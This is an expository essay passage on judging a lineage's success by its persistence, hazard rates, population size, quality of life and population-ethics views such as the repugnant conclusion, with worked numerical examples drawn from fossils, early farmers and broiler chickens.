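By his definition, ants were already successful during the tens of millions of years when they played a modest ecological role. Social insects have since dominated most land habitats for at least 50 million years, according to Harvard Magazine's account of Hölldobler and Wilson's *The Superorganism*.

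Dominance is also a poor guide to how long a species will last. In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) found that the durations of fossil mammal species correlate only very weakly with the largest range each one reached. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* reports no link between relative abundance and duration in species of radiolarians, a group of single-celled marine plankton. But Žliobaitė cites other studies that found a lower extinction risk in species with larger ranges, so being widespread probably helps somewhat.

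### Hazard rates and typical durations

Let h be a lineage's hazard rate, its risk of ending per unit of time. If h is constant, then

- the chance of surviving to time t is e<sup>−ht</sup>
- the expected duration is 1/h
- the half-life, the time by which half of such lineages have ended, is about 0.69/h.

Suppose a group of species has a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per million years. Its species last 2 million years on average, but half of them die out within 1.4 million, and about 8% last more than 5 million. Because the hazard is constant, a species' age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. A species that has already lasted 5 million years will last another 2 million on average, just like a new one.

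Species last much longer in some groups than in others. Frozen Evolution's *Extinction predispositions* gives an average of 10 to 20 million years for species of marine mussels and snails, and generally well under 5 million for mammals. If the risk of extinction is constant over time, these averages imply extinction rates of 0.05 to 0.1 per species per million years for the mussels and snails, and generally more than 0.2 for mammals. Marine animal genera, which can contain many species, last about 27 million years on average, according to *Longevity of orders is related to the longevity of their constituent genera*, though most last less than that.

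*Homo erectus* had a fairly ordinary duration for a mammal. *Javanese Homo erectus on the move in SE Asia circa 1.8 Ma* dates its arrival on Java to about 1.8 million years ago, and its last known remains there are a little over 100,000 years old, so it lasted about 1.7 million years on that island alone. Earlier work on animal teeth from the site where those last remains were found had suggested that they might be only 35,000 to 50,000 years old, but that would barely change the total. *The Age of the 20 Meter Solo River Terrace, Java, Indonesia* puts the species' last appearance in Africa at about a million years ago and in China at perhaps 300,000, so its record depends heavily on one population at the edge of its range.

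*Homo sapiens* could still overtake it. If human species' risk of extinction stayed constant over time and they lasted 2 million years on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, *Homo sapiens* would have about a 47% chance of lasting the further 1.5 million years it needs to reach 1.8 million.

### Van Valen's law

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen claimed that a taxonomic group's risk of extinction does not depend on its age. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, he had set out to show that the risk rises with age, but found that it does not. His data covered the durations of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He plotted the share of lineages that survived to each age on a logarithmic scale, where a constant risk gives a straight line. He later restated the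 claim in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* with its main restriction, that the risk is constant within a group of ecologically similar lineages but differs between such groups.

Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis is named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. According to the hypothesis, a species that adapts gains no lasting safety, because its competitors keep adapting too. If Van Valen was right, surviving longer does not make a lineage less likely to go extinct.

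Later tests have given mixed results. Žliobaitė ran what she believes is the first systematic test on mammal species, rather than on genera or families as in earlier work. She found nearly straight lines in all six of the largest orders. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, were an exception, because their extinction risk seemed to rise with age. She warns that the hominin data are sparse and that researchers may have divided the fossils into too many species.

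Older marine genera survive extinctions better than younger ones, whereas Van Valen's law predicts that age makes no difference. A mixture of lineages with different constant hazards would produce this pattern even if no lineage became tougher with age. Suppose that 500 genera have a hazard of 0.1 per million years and another 500 have a hazard of 0.01, for an average of 0.055. After 20 million years, about 68 of the first group and 409 of the second remain, and the average has fallen to 0.023 because most of the high-hazard genera have died out.

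The preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this effect is enough to explain the marine record. Its model gives each genus a fixed, random toughness. At each of 84 extinction events, the model multiplies every genus's toughness by a random luck factor, then removes the lowest scorers until as many have died as in the fossil record. Without luck, the model exaggerated the advantage of old genera. With the best-fitting amount of luck, it explained about 64% of the variation in survival rates, and letting genera grow tougher with age did not noticeably improve the fit. About 57% of the simulated extinctions were of genera that would have survived with average luck. Some individual lineages may still have become tougher, since the model tests only the pattern across all genera.

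University of Zurich's *Young Shark Species More Vulnerable to Extinction* reports that shark and ray species in their first four million years were also significantly more likely to die out than older ones. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, points out that a higher risk for young species is compatible with the Red Queen hypothesis. For instance, high-risk species die young, and new species often start with a small range. *The Clade Replacement Theory* (2024) finds no scientific consensus on whether age affects extinction risk.

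A long record of survival can be good evidence that a lineage was robust from the start, but it is much weaker evidence that surviving made the lineage more robust.

### Trading numbers for time

Population size and hazard together determine a population's expected total of individual-centuries, where one individual-century is one individual living for one century. If a population has N members and a constant hazard of h per century, this total is N/h, so halving the hazard raises it as much as doubling the population.

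| | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Hazard per century | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected duration | 1,000 centuries | 100 centuries |
| Expected individual-centuries | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Chance of lasting 100 centuries | 90% | 37% |
| Expected individual-centuries in the first 100 centuries | 95 billion | 632 billion |

The two populations have the same total of expected individual-centuries. Someone who wants the population to still exist in 10,000 years should prefer the smaller one, while someone who counts only the next 10,000 years should prefer the larger, which has more than six times as many expected individual-centuries in that period. The total also doesn't measure how good those centuries are for the individuals who live them.

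Uncertainty about the hazard can break the tie. Suppose the larger population's hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% per century. The average hazard is still 1%, but the expected duration is about 526 centuries, the average of 1,000 and about 53. The expected total is more than five times as large as before, and about 95% of it comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Dividing by the average hazard can therefore badly underestimate a population's expected duration.

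### Recovering from shocks and resisting invasion

People often call a population "stable" if it lasts, but they also use the word for populations that recover quickly from a shock or keep out new types. A population can do any one of these without the others.

A population that recovers quickly from a small disturbance may not survive a large one. Suppose two populations normally have 1,000 members each. After a mild drought, one is almost back to normal within five years, while the other takes fifty. But the faster one collapses if it falls below 400, and the slower one can recover from as few as 50. A drought that kills 70% of each leaves 300, which is too few for the faster population to survive but enough for the slower one to recover. A population can also last without its numbers ever becoming stable. The ecologist C. S. Holling made this point in 1973 about the spruce budworm, a moth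 whose caterpillars strip North American forests in some years and are rare for decades in between.

Resistance to invasion has a formal definition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price introduced in 1973. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to a player of strategy S against a player of T. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either

- E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
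- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

When S is common, almost every opponent plays S, so the first condition compares how well S and T do against S. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on how well each does in the rare meetings with T. Tit-for-tat fails this test because it ties with always-cooperate on both comparisons.

A strategy can be evolutionarily stable and bad for everyone who uses it. Imagine a forest where each short tree gets 10 units of energy from sunlight. A tall tree among short ones shades its neighbours and gets 12 units, after subtracting the energy used to grow its trunk, so tall trees spread. Once all are tall, they shade each other and get only 6 units each. A short tree among tall ones would get only 4, so being tall is evolutionarily stable, even though every tree got more energy when all of them were short.

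An evolutionarily stable strategy may not last either. In the earlier example of evolutionary suicide, ordinary members could never invade a population of selfish ones, yet the selfish population shrank until it went extinct. Evolutionary stability depends only on how a strategy does relative to its rivals, so it doesn't account for anything that harms them all equally.

### When a lineage changes

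How long a lineage lasts also depends on how much it can change and still count as the same one. Suppose a population changes steadily for 6 million years without splitting. A palaeontologist who gives all its fossils one name records a species that lasted 6 million years. A colleague who divides them into three records species that lasted 2 million years each, and two extinctions in which no population died out. Biologists call these pseudoextinctions. The choice of names can affect a study's results. When Žliobaitė used a classification with fewer hominin species, hominins looked more like other mammals.

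Wilson's use of clades avoids this problem, because a clade continues as long as it has any living descendants. A clade is also more likely to survive than a single species. A species with an extinction hazard of 0.5 per million years has a chance of e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7%, of surviving 10 million years. If it and its descendants each split into new species at the same rate, the chance that at least one of these species is alive by then is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 10), or about 17%. A clade can become safer with age by gaining branches, even if none of its species becomes safer.

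*Homo erectus* may have persisted through descendant species even if it was not an ancestor of modern humans. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* describes the small island species *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* as likely relatives of *Homo erectus*. Their most recent remains are about 60,000 and 67,000 years old, respectively. If they descended from *Homo erectus*, its clade outlived the species' last known population on Java by tens of thousands of years.

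Comparing how long clades have lasted still requires choosing a starting point for each lineage and giving a reason for the choice. All living species descend from the earliest life, so if a lineage starts with its first ancestor, every species alive today has lasted about 4 billion years and they all tie. The same is true when a developer replaces one AI model with another built from it.

### A quiet past

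A lineage may also have lasted because it faced no serious threat. The dodo, a flightless bird, lived on Mauritius without large predators, but died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing there in 1598. Its long survival was little evidence of how it would cope with hunters, rats and pigs.

The fossil record has similar cases on a larger scale. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that older insect lineages died out at higher rates during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, although age had no effect on risk in the calmer periods before and after it. The paper suggests that the older lineages had adapted to the environment that the crisis destroyed. In *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, age made no difference to dinosaurs' extinction risk before 76 million years ago, but older species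 were at greater risk in the decline that followed. Tikhonov and colleagues found that two fairly mild events, each killing less than 15% of marine genera, removed an unusual number of very old ones. Those genera had survived worse extinctions, but perhaps had not faced the same kind of stress before.

A species' long survival can still help us estimate an upper limit on the risk from long-standing dangers. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years. If it had faced a constant extinction risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year, its chance of lasting that long would have been less than 5%. The combined risk from dangers present throughout that time, such as volcanoes and asteroids, is therefore probably below about 0.1% per century. This calculation is somewhat too reassuring, because only a species that survived can make it. It also gives no upper limit for the risk from nuclear weapons,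 which have existed for less than a century.

### Can selection act on persistence alone?

Natural selection usually happens because some types leave more offspring than others and pass on the traits that made them successful. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argued in 2008 that this account is too narrow, and that fitness should mean a lineage's tendency to persist. One of his examples is the quaking aspen. A whole grove can be a single organism whose trunks grow from shared roots, and it may survive for thousands of years by spreading and replacing its trunks. Counting its offspring would miss much of what makes it successful. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, had also objected to defining fitness by number of offspring, though he preferred to measure the energy a lineage has available for expansion.

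The biologist W. Ford Doolittle extended this idea in 2014. He had been an early critic of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. His objection was that the Earth's biosphere does not reproduce or compete with others. He later argued that differences in survival might be enough for traits that aid survival to accumulate without reproduction, because something that lasts longer has more time to acquire more of them.

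The thousand marine genera in the earlier example show part of this process. The robust genera rose from 50% to 86% of the total, although none of them multiplied. But the total fell from 1,000 to 477, and no genus gained a new trait. Some biologists would call this "sorting" and use "selection" more narrowly.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains that reproduction makes further improvements more likely, because when a useful trait spreads, the next improvement can arise in any of the many individuals that have it. Suppose each individual has a one-in-a-million chance of a further improvement in each generation. With 400 survivors that never multiply, one will take about 2,500 generations on average to appear. If the same type has multiplied to 400 million, about 400 will appear in every generation.

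Doolittle can reply that time makes up for small numbers, since something that lasts ten times as long has ten times as many chances. This is true, but reproduction can increase the number of chances far more quickly, so persistence alone doesn't explain complex adaptations well. It better explains why the lineages alive today tend to be durable. Even this is hard to test for the biosphere, because nobody has found another one, living or dead, to compare it with.

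## Quality of life weighed against population size

A lineage can grow and last a long time even if its members live badly. The change from foraging to farming may be an example. The world probably had a few million people when farming began about 12,000 years ago, and some 200 to 300 million by 2,000 years ago. But the skeletons of many early farmers suggest that they had less healthy childhoods than the foragers before them.

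### Health and height in the change to farming

Height is the most common evidence, because children who are often ill or badly fed tend to become shorter adults. In the 1980s, researchers linked the change to farming with shorter adults and more signs of bone disease, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods and faced a greater risk of famine, and their settled villages exposed them to more infections. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In South Asia, men became about 9 centimetres shorter, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*, though the remains are unevenly spread over time and place.

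Farming also helped populations grow. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* explains that settled life shortens the interval between births. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that the population rose when farming arrived, although early farmers had smaller bodies. It suggests that energy that would have gone into bodily growth may have gone either into fighting disease or into having more children. The second explanation would help explain both the smaller bodies and the larger population.

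The decline was not universal. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In most regions, people began getting smaller before they took up farming. Men in the Levant, where farming began earliest, became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, then stayed about the same height for 6,000 years. Height was also stable in China. In Central and Northern Europe, people became taller around the time gene variants for digesting milk in adulthood were spreading. Stock and colleagues think milk helped them grow, although these variants have no direct link to body size in modern British data.

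Where farming did stunt growth, later generations could recover. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

Genes complicate the comparison, because migrants brought farming to much of Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers had genes for tallness and that genetic height fell dramatically with the change to farming. Early farmers could therefore have been shorter than foragers even with equally good childhoods. Penn State's *First European farmers' heights did not meet expectations* describes a study that compared the height of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height their DNA predicted. By this measure, early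 farmers were still about 1.5 inches (3.8 centimetres) shorter than hunter-gatherers, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022), and people had recovered most of this by the Iron Age. When the researchers also allowed for differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to about 2.8 centimetres, which could be due to chance.

Cemeteries can also make a growing population look less healthy than it is. If half of all people die in infancy and half at 60, the average age at death in a stable population is 30. But if births rise by 1% a year, the people dying at 60 were born when there were only 55% as many births a year as now, so the average age at death falls to about 21, although life expectancy is still 30. Damaged bones are also ambiguous, because a lesion takes time to form, and a skeleton that has one may belong to someone who survived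 an illness that killed others quickly. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* cautions that farmers' weaker bones did not necessarily break more often, if they were still strong enough for the loads they carried.

Early farmers in several regions probably had worse childhood health than foragers, but this was not true everywhere and was not permanent. Skeletons provide little evidence about other parts of a good life, such as friendship or freedom.

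### Farmed chickens

For chickens, the conflict between numbers and quality of life is much clearer. People slaughter about 75 billion chickens a year, mostly broilers (chickens raised for meat). Poultry have more than twice the total biomass of wild birds. A broiler on an intensive farm usually lives for five to seven weeks, though a chicken can live for several years.

Chickens raised for meat live so briefly that comparing them with humans depends on whether one counts lives or time lived. Each year 75 billion are killed, more than 500 for every human baby born. But if each lives six weeks, they live about 8.7 billion years in total, only slightly more than the 8 billion years that people live in a year.

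Breeders have made broilers grow much faster. Canadian researchers raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Modern broilers often have trouble walking under their own weight. Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 British broilers in the 2000s, at an average age of 40 days, and found that about 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk. In another experiment, lame broilers chose more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy ones did, and the lamest birds ate the most of it, which suggests that lameness is painful.

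The birds that farmers keep for breeding have the same appetite but must live much longer. Farmers feed them far less than they would eat, because otherwise they would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile.

Fast growth helps explain both the number of broilers and their poor welfare. It makes chicken meat cheap, so people buy more of it and farmers raise more birds. Someone could reply that most of these birds would otherwise never have lived, and that a short life may be better than none. This defence works only if the good in a broiler's life outweighs the bad, and if adding such a life makes the world better.

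### Flourishing and its distribution

The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes proposes judging human success by whether individuals have opportunities to flourish and how fairly a society distributes those opportunities. By this standard, the population growth that followed farming was not a success in itself. Opportunities may have been unequal even within households. Women in early farming communities in Central Europe were unusually short, perhaps because families gave boys more food when it was scarce.

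A simple average doesn't show how evenly welfare is distributed. Suppose everyone in one society has a welfare of 50, while in another half the people have 90 and half have 10. Both average 50. One way to account for the distribution is to use the geometric mean, as the United Nations does in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index. The equal society still scores 50, but the unequal one scores 30, the square root of 90 × 10.

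By this measure, a society where everyone has 31 also beats the unequal one, though its average welfare is much lower. Someone has to decide how much average welfare to give up for equality, and the geometric mean is only one possible answer. People also have to agree on what counts as flourishing. McShea suggests that people from different cultures could agree more easily on health than on income, and more easily on meeting basic needs than on expanding the species' habitat.

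Fuentes's standard works better for human beings than for comparisons between species. It is hard to say what a fair distribution of opportunities would mean in an ant colony, and comparing chickens with people requires a way to measure the welfare of both.

### Estimating welfare across species

Animals cannot describe how they feel, so researchers use indirect evidence. In preference tests, they measure how hard an animal will work for something. Hens about to lay will push open a heavy door to reach a nest. In judgement-bias tests, researchers train an animal to expect food after one tone and something unpleasant after another, then play a tone in between. Animals kept in poor conditions tend to react as if they expect something unpleasant. Researchers also check for injuries and measure heart rate and stress hormones. These hormones can also rise during mating or exercise, so a high level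 does not prove that an animal is suffering.

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, tries to put different harms on one scale by estimating the time animals spend in pain. It sorts pain into four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Suppose a leg disorder affects 30% of birds for ten days, and those birds are in disabling pain for half of the 16 hours they are awake each day. The average bird in the flock then has 0.3 × 10 × 16 × 0.5 = 24 hours of disabling pain. The group estimates that slower-growing breeds and better housing would spare each broiler about 33 hours of disabling pain (uncertainty range 13 to 53 hours), or roughly two-thirds of the total from the problems it studied.

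These estimates show which problems cause the most pain, but the intensities rest partly on expert judgement. They also provide no way to weigh an hour of disabling pain against a minute of excruciating pain, or pain against pleasure. Even a perfect record of a bird's pain would not show whether its life was worth living.

A team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated the "welfare ranges" of different species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst that a member of a species can feel, relative to the same difference in humans. The team examined more than 90 traits that might indicate a species' welfare range, such as learning from punishment, and combined several ways of turning them into a number. It also adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything. Its middle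 estimate was about 0.33 for chickens and 0.52 for pigs, compared with 1 for humans. The 90% range for chickens was 0.002 to 0.87.

Estimates this far apart can change the result of a comparison. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50, and a chicken's welfare is halfway between neutral and the worst it can feel. The chicken is at about −8 if its welfare range is 0.33, −0.05 if it is 0.002, and about −22 if it is 0.87. If 8 billion people average 25, their total is 200 billion. If 8.7 billion chickens are alive at a time, their total could be anywhere from −0.4 billion, which hardly matters, to about −190 billion, which nearly cancels the human total.

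The main assumptions behind the estimates are that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, that the best and worst experiences are equally far from neutral, and that the same amount of welfare counts equally in any species. Someone who thinks a good life also requires achievement or deep relationships would reject the first. Critics also doubt that having more of the listed traits makes pain more intense. A chicken might even suffer more because it cannot understand why it hurts or that the pain will end. Chickens have only about 0.3% as many neurons as people, however, and if welfare ranges were proportional to neurons, the chicken's would be about a hundred times smaller than Fischer's middle estimate. Nobody has a direct measurement that could show which method is right, and researchers have even less evidence about AI systems, which share neither a nervous system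 nor an evolutionary history with people.

### Total, average and critical-level views

Even if researchers could measure welfare exactly, they would still need a rule for comparing a small population living well with a large one living less well. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys such rules and gives a formula for each. Let N be the number of individuals, w their average welfare, and c a fixed critical level. A life with zero welfare is neither worth living nor worse than nothing.

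- On the total view, the value of a population is N × w.
- On the average view, it is w.
- On the critical-level view, it is N × (w − c), so a new life adds value only if its welfare is above c.

N includes everyone who ever lives, so persistence counts as well as numbers.

| | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 1 billion | 30 billion |
| Welfare of each life | 50 | 2 |
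| Total value | 50 billion | 60 billion |
| Average value | 50 | 2 |
| Critical-level value, with c = 1 | 49 billion | 30 billion |

The larger population wins on the total view and loses on the other two. The critical level does not have to be high to reverse the order, since the two populations tie at about 0.34 and the smaller one wins at any higher level.

The total view is just as sensitive to mistakes about where zero is. If researchers had placed it 1 point too low, the lives in the table would really have a welfare of 49 and 1, for totals of 49 and 30 billion. A small error about which lives are worth living can decide the comparison when the larger population's welfare is close to zero. Broilers' welfare might be close to zero or well below it. If it is below zero, breeding more of them makes things worse on the total view.

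Greaves describes a standard objection to each view. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion, that a population of people with wonderful lives is worse than some vast population whose lives are barely worth living. On this view, more than 5 trillion people with a welfare of 0.1 each would be better than 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each.

The average view avoids this, but it can rank adding miserable people above adding happy ones. If 1 billion people are at 50, adding 100 million at −10 lowers the average to about 44.5, while adding 5 billion at 30 lowers it to about 33.3. The average view therefore ranks the first addition higher, even though the 100 million would have lives worse than never existing and the 5 billion would have good lives. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

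The critical-level view can lead to the same result. With a critical level of 1, adding a billion lives at 0.5 reduces the value of the population by 0.5 billion. Adding 10 million lives at −40 reduces it by only 0.41 billion, so adding the tormented lives is the better option on this view. A low critical level also permits something close to the repugnant conclusion, with a vast number of lives just above the critical level instead of just above zero. Raising the level makes that result easier to accept, but then more good lives fall below it and count as making the world worse.

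Many people would reject all three formulas because they think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". This view is hard to turn into a consistent ranking. If a world with an extra person whose quality of life is 5 is exactly as good as the world without her, and so is a world where her quality of life is 100, then the two worlds with her must be equally good, even though the second is clearly better.

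### The repugnant conclusion, step by step

The repugnant conclusion can also be reached without the total view. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named it in 1984, derived it from premises that many people accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains. The argument can start with population A, 1 billion people who each have a quality of life of 50.

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. So A+, which has the same billion at 50 and another billion at 30, is not worse than A.
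2. Making welfare equal while raising its total makes things better. So B, with 2 billion people at 41, is better than A+, where the average is 40.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B is better than A.

The same steps lead from B to a population of 4 billion with slightly lower welfare, and so on. If each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by 18%, as the first did, then after 20 rounds there are about a million billion people with welfare just under 1. The argument implies that this population is better than A.

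A theory can avoid the conclusion by denying one of the premises. On the average view, the first premise is false because adding people at 30 lowers the average. On the critical-level view, it is false only if the added lives are below the critical level.

The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a view on which the second premise is false. It gives full weight to the best-off person's welfare and slightly less weight to each next-best-off person's. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, two people with welfare of 100 and 20 have a combined value of about 118.2. If both have 61, the value is about 116.5, so the unequal pair counts as better even though its total welfare is lower. Sider meant the view only as a demonstration, because hardly anyone thinks inequality is good in itself.

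In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He argues that there may be no precise fact about how two very different things compare. Life as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than life as a doctor. Life as a slightly more successful writer would be better than that writer's life, but not necessarily better than the doctor's. In the same way, B could be better than A+ without being better than A.

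This does not block every argument for the conclusion. Another argument assumes that enough extra people can always make up for a slight loss in everyone's quality of life. Each population in the series is then better than the one before, so the last is better than the first, because "better than" is transitive even if "not worse than" is not.

Parfit answers that some good things in life are worth more than any quantity of lesser ones. He had once suggested that people at the end of the series might have only muzak (bland background music) and potatoes, and on his view no number of such lives could make up for losing the best things in life. The difficulty is that each step in the series is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof that, if a view like this is right, some number of days of one kind must outweigh any number of days of an almost identical but worse kind.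 Parfit replies that the comparisons are imprecise within certain zones, so there is no sharp boundary. This makes the view less arbitrary, but anyone using it to rank populations still has to say roughly where the zones lie.

### Whether a theory must avoid the conclusion

Several philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions together. One such set requires a theory to avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions and never to favour inequality for its own sake. Greaves points out that every such proof so far requires a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion or something close to it, so none of the proofs rules out a theory that accepts that conclusion.

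Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) recommends accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. He argues that opposition to it rests only on intuition, which several biases may distort, and that theories designed to avoid it have even stranger results. One possible bias is that people cannot grasp very large numbers, so they underestimate the total value of billions of small benefits. Parfit was not persuaded, because someone who believes that no number of barely worthwhile lives could be better than many excellent ones does not need to picture any particular number.

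Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a statement by 29 researchers, take a more limited position. They agree on three points:

- A theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.
- Other properties of a theory also matter, and may be decisive.

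The statement neither endorses the conclusion nor supports any population policy. Its signatories have different reasons for signing. Some think the conclusion is true, while others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the question to have an answer. A more practical reason is that the conclusion assumes populations of unlimited size, so theories that disagree about it may give the same advice about every population that could exist.

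Some readers of *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online summary of a signed statement, objected that the statement relied on its signatories' reputations and did not survey researchers who disagreed. Others replied that collecting existing arguments in one place can benefit a field. The statement is good evidence that many specialists would not reject the total view solely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the total view is right.

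### When competition for numbers lowers quality

Choosing between population size and quality of life becomes a practical question when growth makes lives worse. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until food is scarce enough to stop it.

Suppose an area of land produces 1,000 rations of food a year, shared equally, and births match deaths when each person gets one ration, the subsistence level. With 500 people, each gets two rations, so the population grows until it reaches 1,000 and each gets one. If a better plough then doubles the harvest, the population grows to 2,000 and each person is back to one ration. In the long run, the plough increases the population but doesn't leave people better fed.

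A group could avoid this by having fewer children, but competition can undo its restraint. Suppose ordinary families grow at a yearly rate of 0.02 × (rations per head − 1), and restrained families at a rate 0.01 lower. Restrained families living alone settle at 667 people with 1.5 rations each. If a few ordinary families arrive and share the same food, they grow by 1% a year at that level. As they multiply, rations per head fall below 1.5 and the restrained families start to decline. Eventually there are 1,000 people, all from ordinary families, with one ration each, so the population has grown by half but each person has a third less food. As in the earlier example of microbes in a chemostat, the type that can get by on less displaces the other.

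Even on the total view, this may be a loss. Suppose that a life on one ration has zero welfare and that welfare rises with the natural logarithm of rations, so each doubling of food adds the same amount.

| Population | Rations per head | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 667 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Total welfare is highest at 368 people, and average welfare is highest at an even smaller population. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that Malthus's followers often assumed the best population was the one with the highest average happiness, whereas utilitarians should seek the highest total. Unrestrained competition in this example produces a population far larger than either optimum. But if life at subsistence is well worth living, total welfare can be highest when the land is full. In this example,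 that would happen if the neutral point were at 0.3 rations instead of 1.

Subsistence in this sense is the level of resources at which births match deaths, which can be well above starvation. If disease kills more people, the survivors can be better fed. After plague killed a third or more of England's population in the fourteenth century, labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next hundred years. Judging by wages alone would overlook the high death rate that helped to keep them up.

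Early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies even as their population grew. This does not fit the simplest version of the model, in which people are well fed while their numbers grow and run short of food only as growth stops. Shorter intervals between births could explain the growth, because they would let a population increase on a poorer diet.

Population growth does not lower quality of life when resources grow faster than the population, or when people have fewer children as they become richer. Both have happened over the past two centuries. World population has risen from about 1 billion to 8 billion, while output per head has risen more than tenfold. Women now have a little over two children on average, down from about five in the 1960s. Larger populations can also produce more inventions, so an extra person can add to the supply of resources as well as use it.

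The link also fails when something other than food limits numbers. Predators can keep a population small enough for the survivors to eat well. Farmers decide how many broiler chickens to raise and feed them plenty, so the birds' poor welfare comes from breeding and housing rather than a shortage of food.

Low birth rates might not last. If some families consistently have more children than others, and their children inherit or learn the tendency, those families will make up a growing share of the population. Birth rates could then rise again. But children often abandon the custom of having large families, and as long as enough of them do, the high-fertility group won't necessarily take over.

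## Combining several measures into one verdict

Someone who has scored two lineages on number, displacement, control, persistence and welfare may still want to know which did better overall. The safest rule ranks one lineage above another only if the first does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This rule needs no common unit, and nobody has to decide how many extra members make up for a loss of welfare.

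### Ranking by every measure at once

This rule's weakness is that it rarely gives an answer. Suppose the five measures are independent, each is equally likely to favour either of two lineages, and there are no ties. The chance that all five favour the same lineage is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or one in 16. Among ten lineages, the rule would rank about three of the 45 pairs. It ranks more pairs when the measures rise together, and fewer when one rises as another falls. *Homo sapiens* is far ahead of *Homo erectus* in numbers but behind in time survived so far, so the rule cannot rank them.

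Adding a measure can undo a ranking but never reverse it, so the rule is more decisive with fewer measures. But leaving a measure out gives it a weight of zero, which is a strong judgement about its importance.

The rule also assumes that more of everything is better. In *Future Human Success*, Desmond (2023) tests a measure by asking whether endless increases in it would be sustainable and desirable. He thinks population size and ecological dominance fail both tests. Beyond some point, a larger population or share of biomass leads to a later fall, and people would not choose a vast population living in misery.

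This is a good reason not to maximise population alone, but it doesn't show that we should ignore population. A species with 50 members would usually be better off with 5,000. If more members are good only up to a point, someone has to specify that point before the safest rule can use population.

### Adding the measures up

A weighted sum can compare any two lineages by multiplying each measure by a weight and adding the results. Suppose lineage A has a population of 10 and a welfare of 2, while B has a population of 4 and a welfare of 6.

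| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 | 4 |
| Welfare | 2 | 6 |
| Sum of the raw numbers | 12 | 10 |
| Sum after dividing each measure by its maximum | 1.33 | 1.40 |

Rescaling measures before adding them changes how much each one counts, which can change the winner. Suppose A leads by 6 on population and B leads by 4 on welfare. Adding the raw numbers counts a unit of each equally, so A wins. Dividing each measure by its maximum makes a unit of population worth 1/10 and a unit of welfare worth 1/6, a ratio of 0.6. B wins whenever this ratio is below two-thirds, so B wins after rescaling.

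Dividing by the maximum also makes the result depend on which other lineages are compared. Suppose lineage C, with a population of 1 and a welfare of 12, joins the comparison. The scores become 1.17 for A, 1.10 for C and 0.90 for B. A is now ahead of B again, although neither has changed and C did not win.

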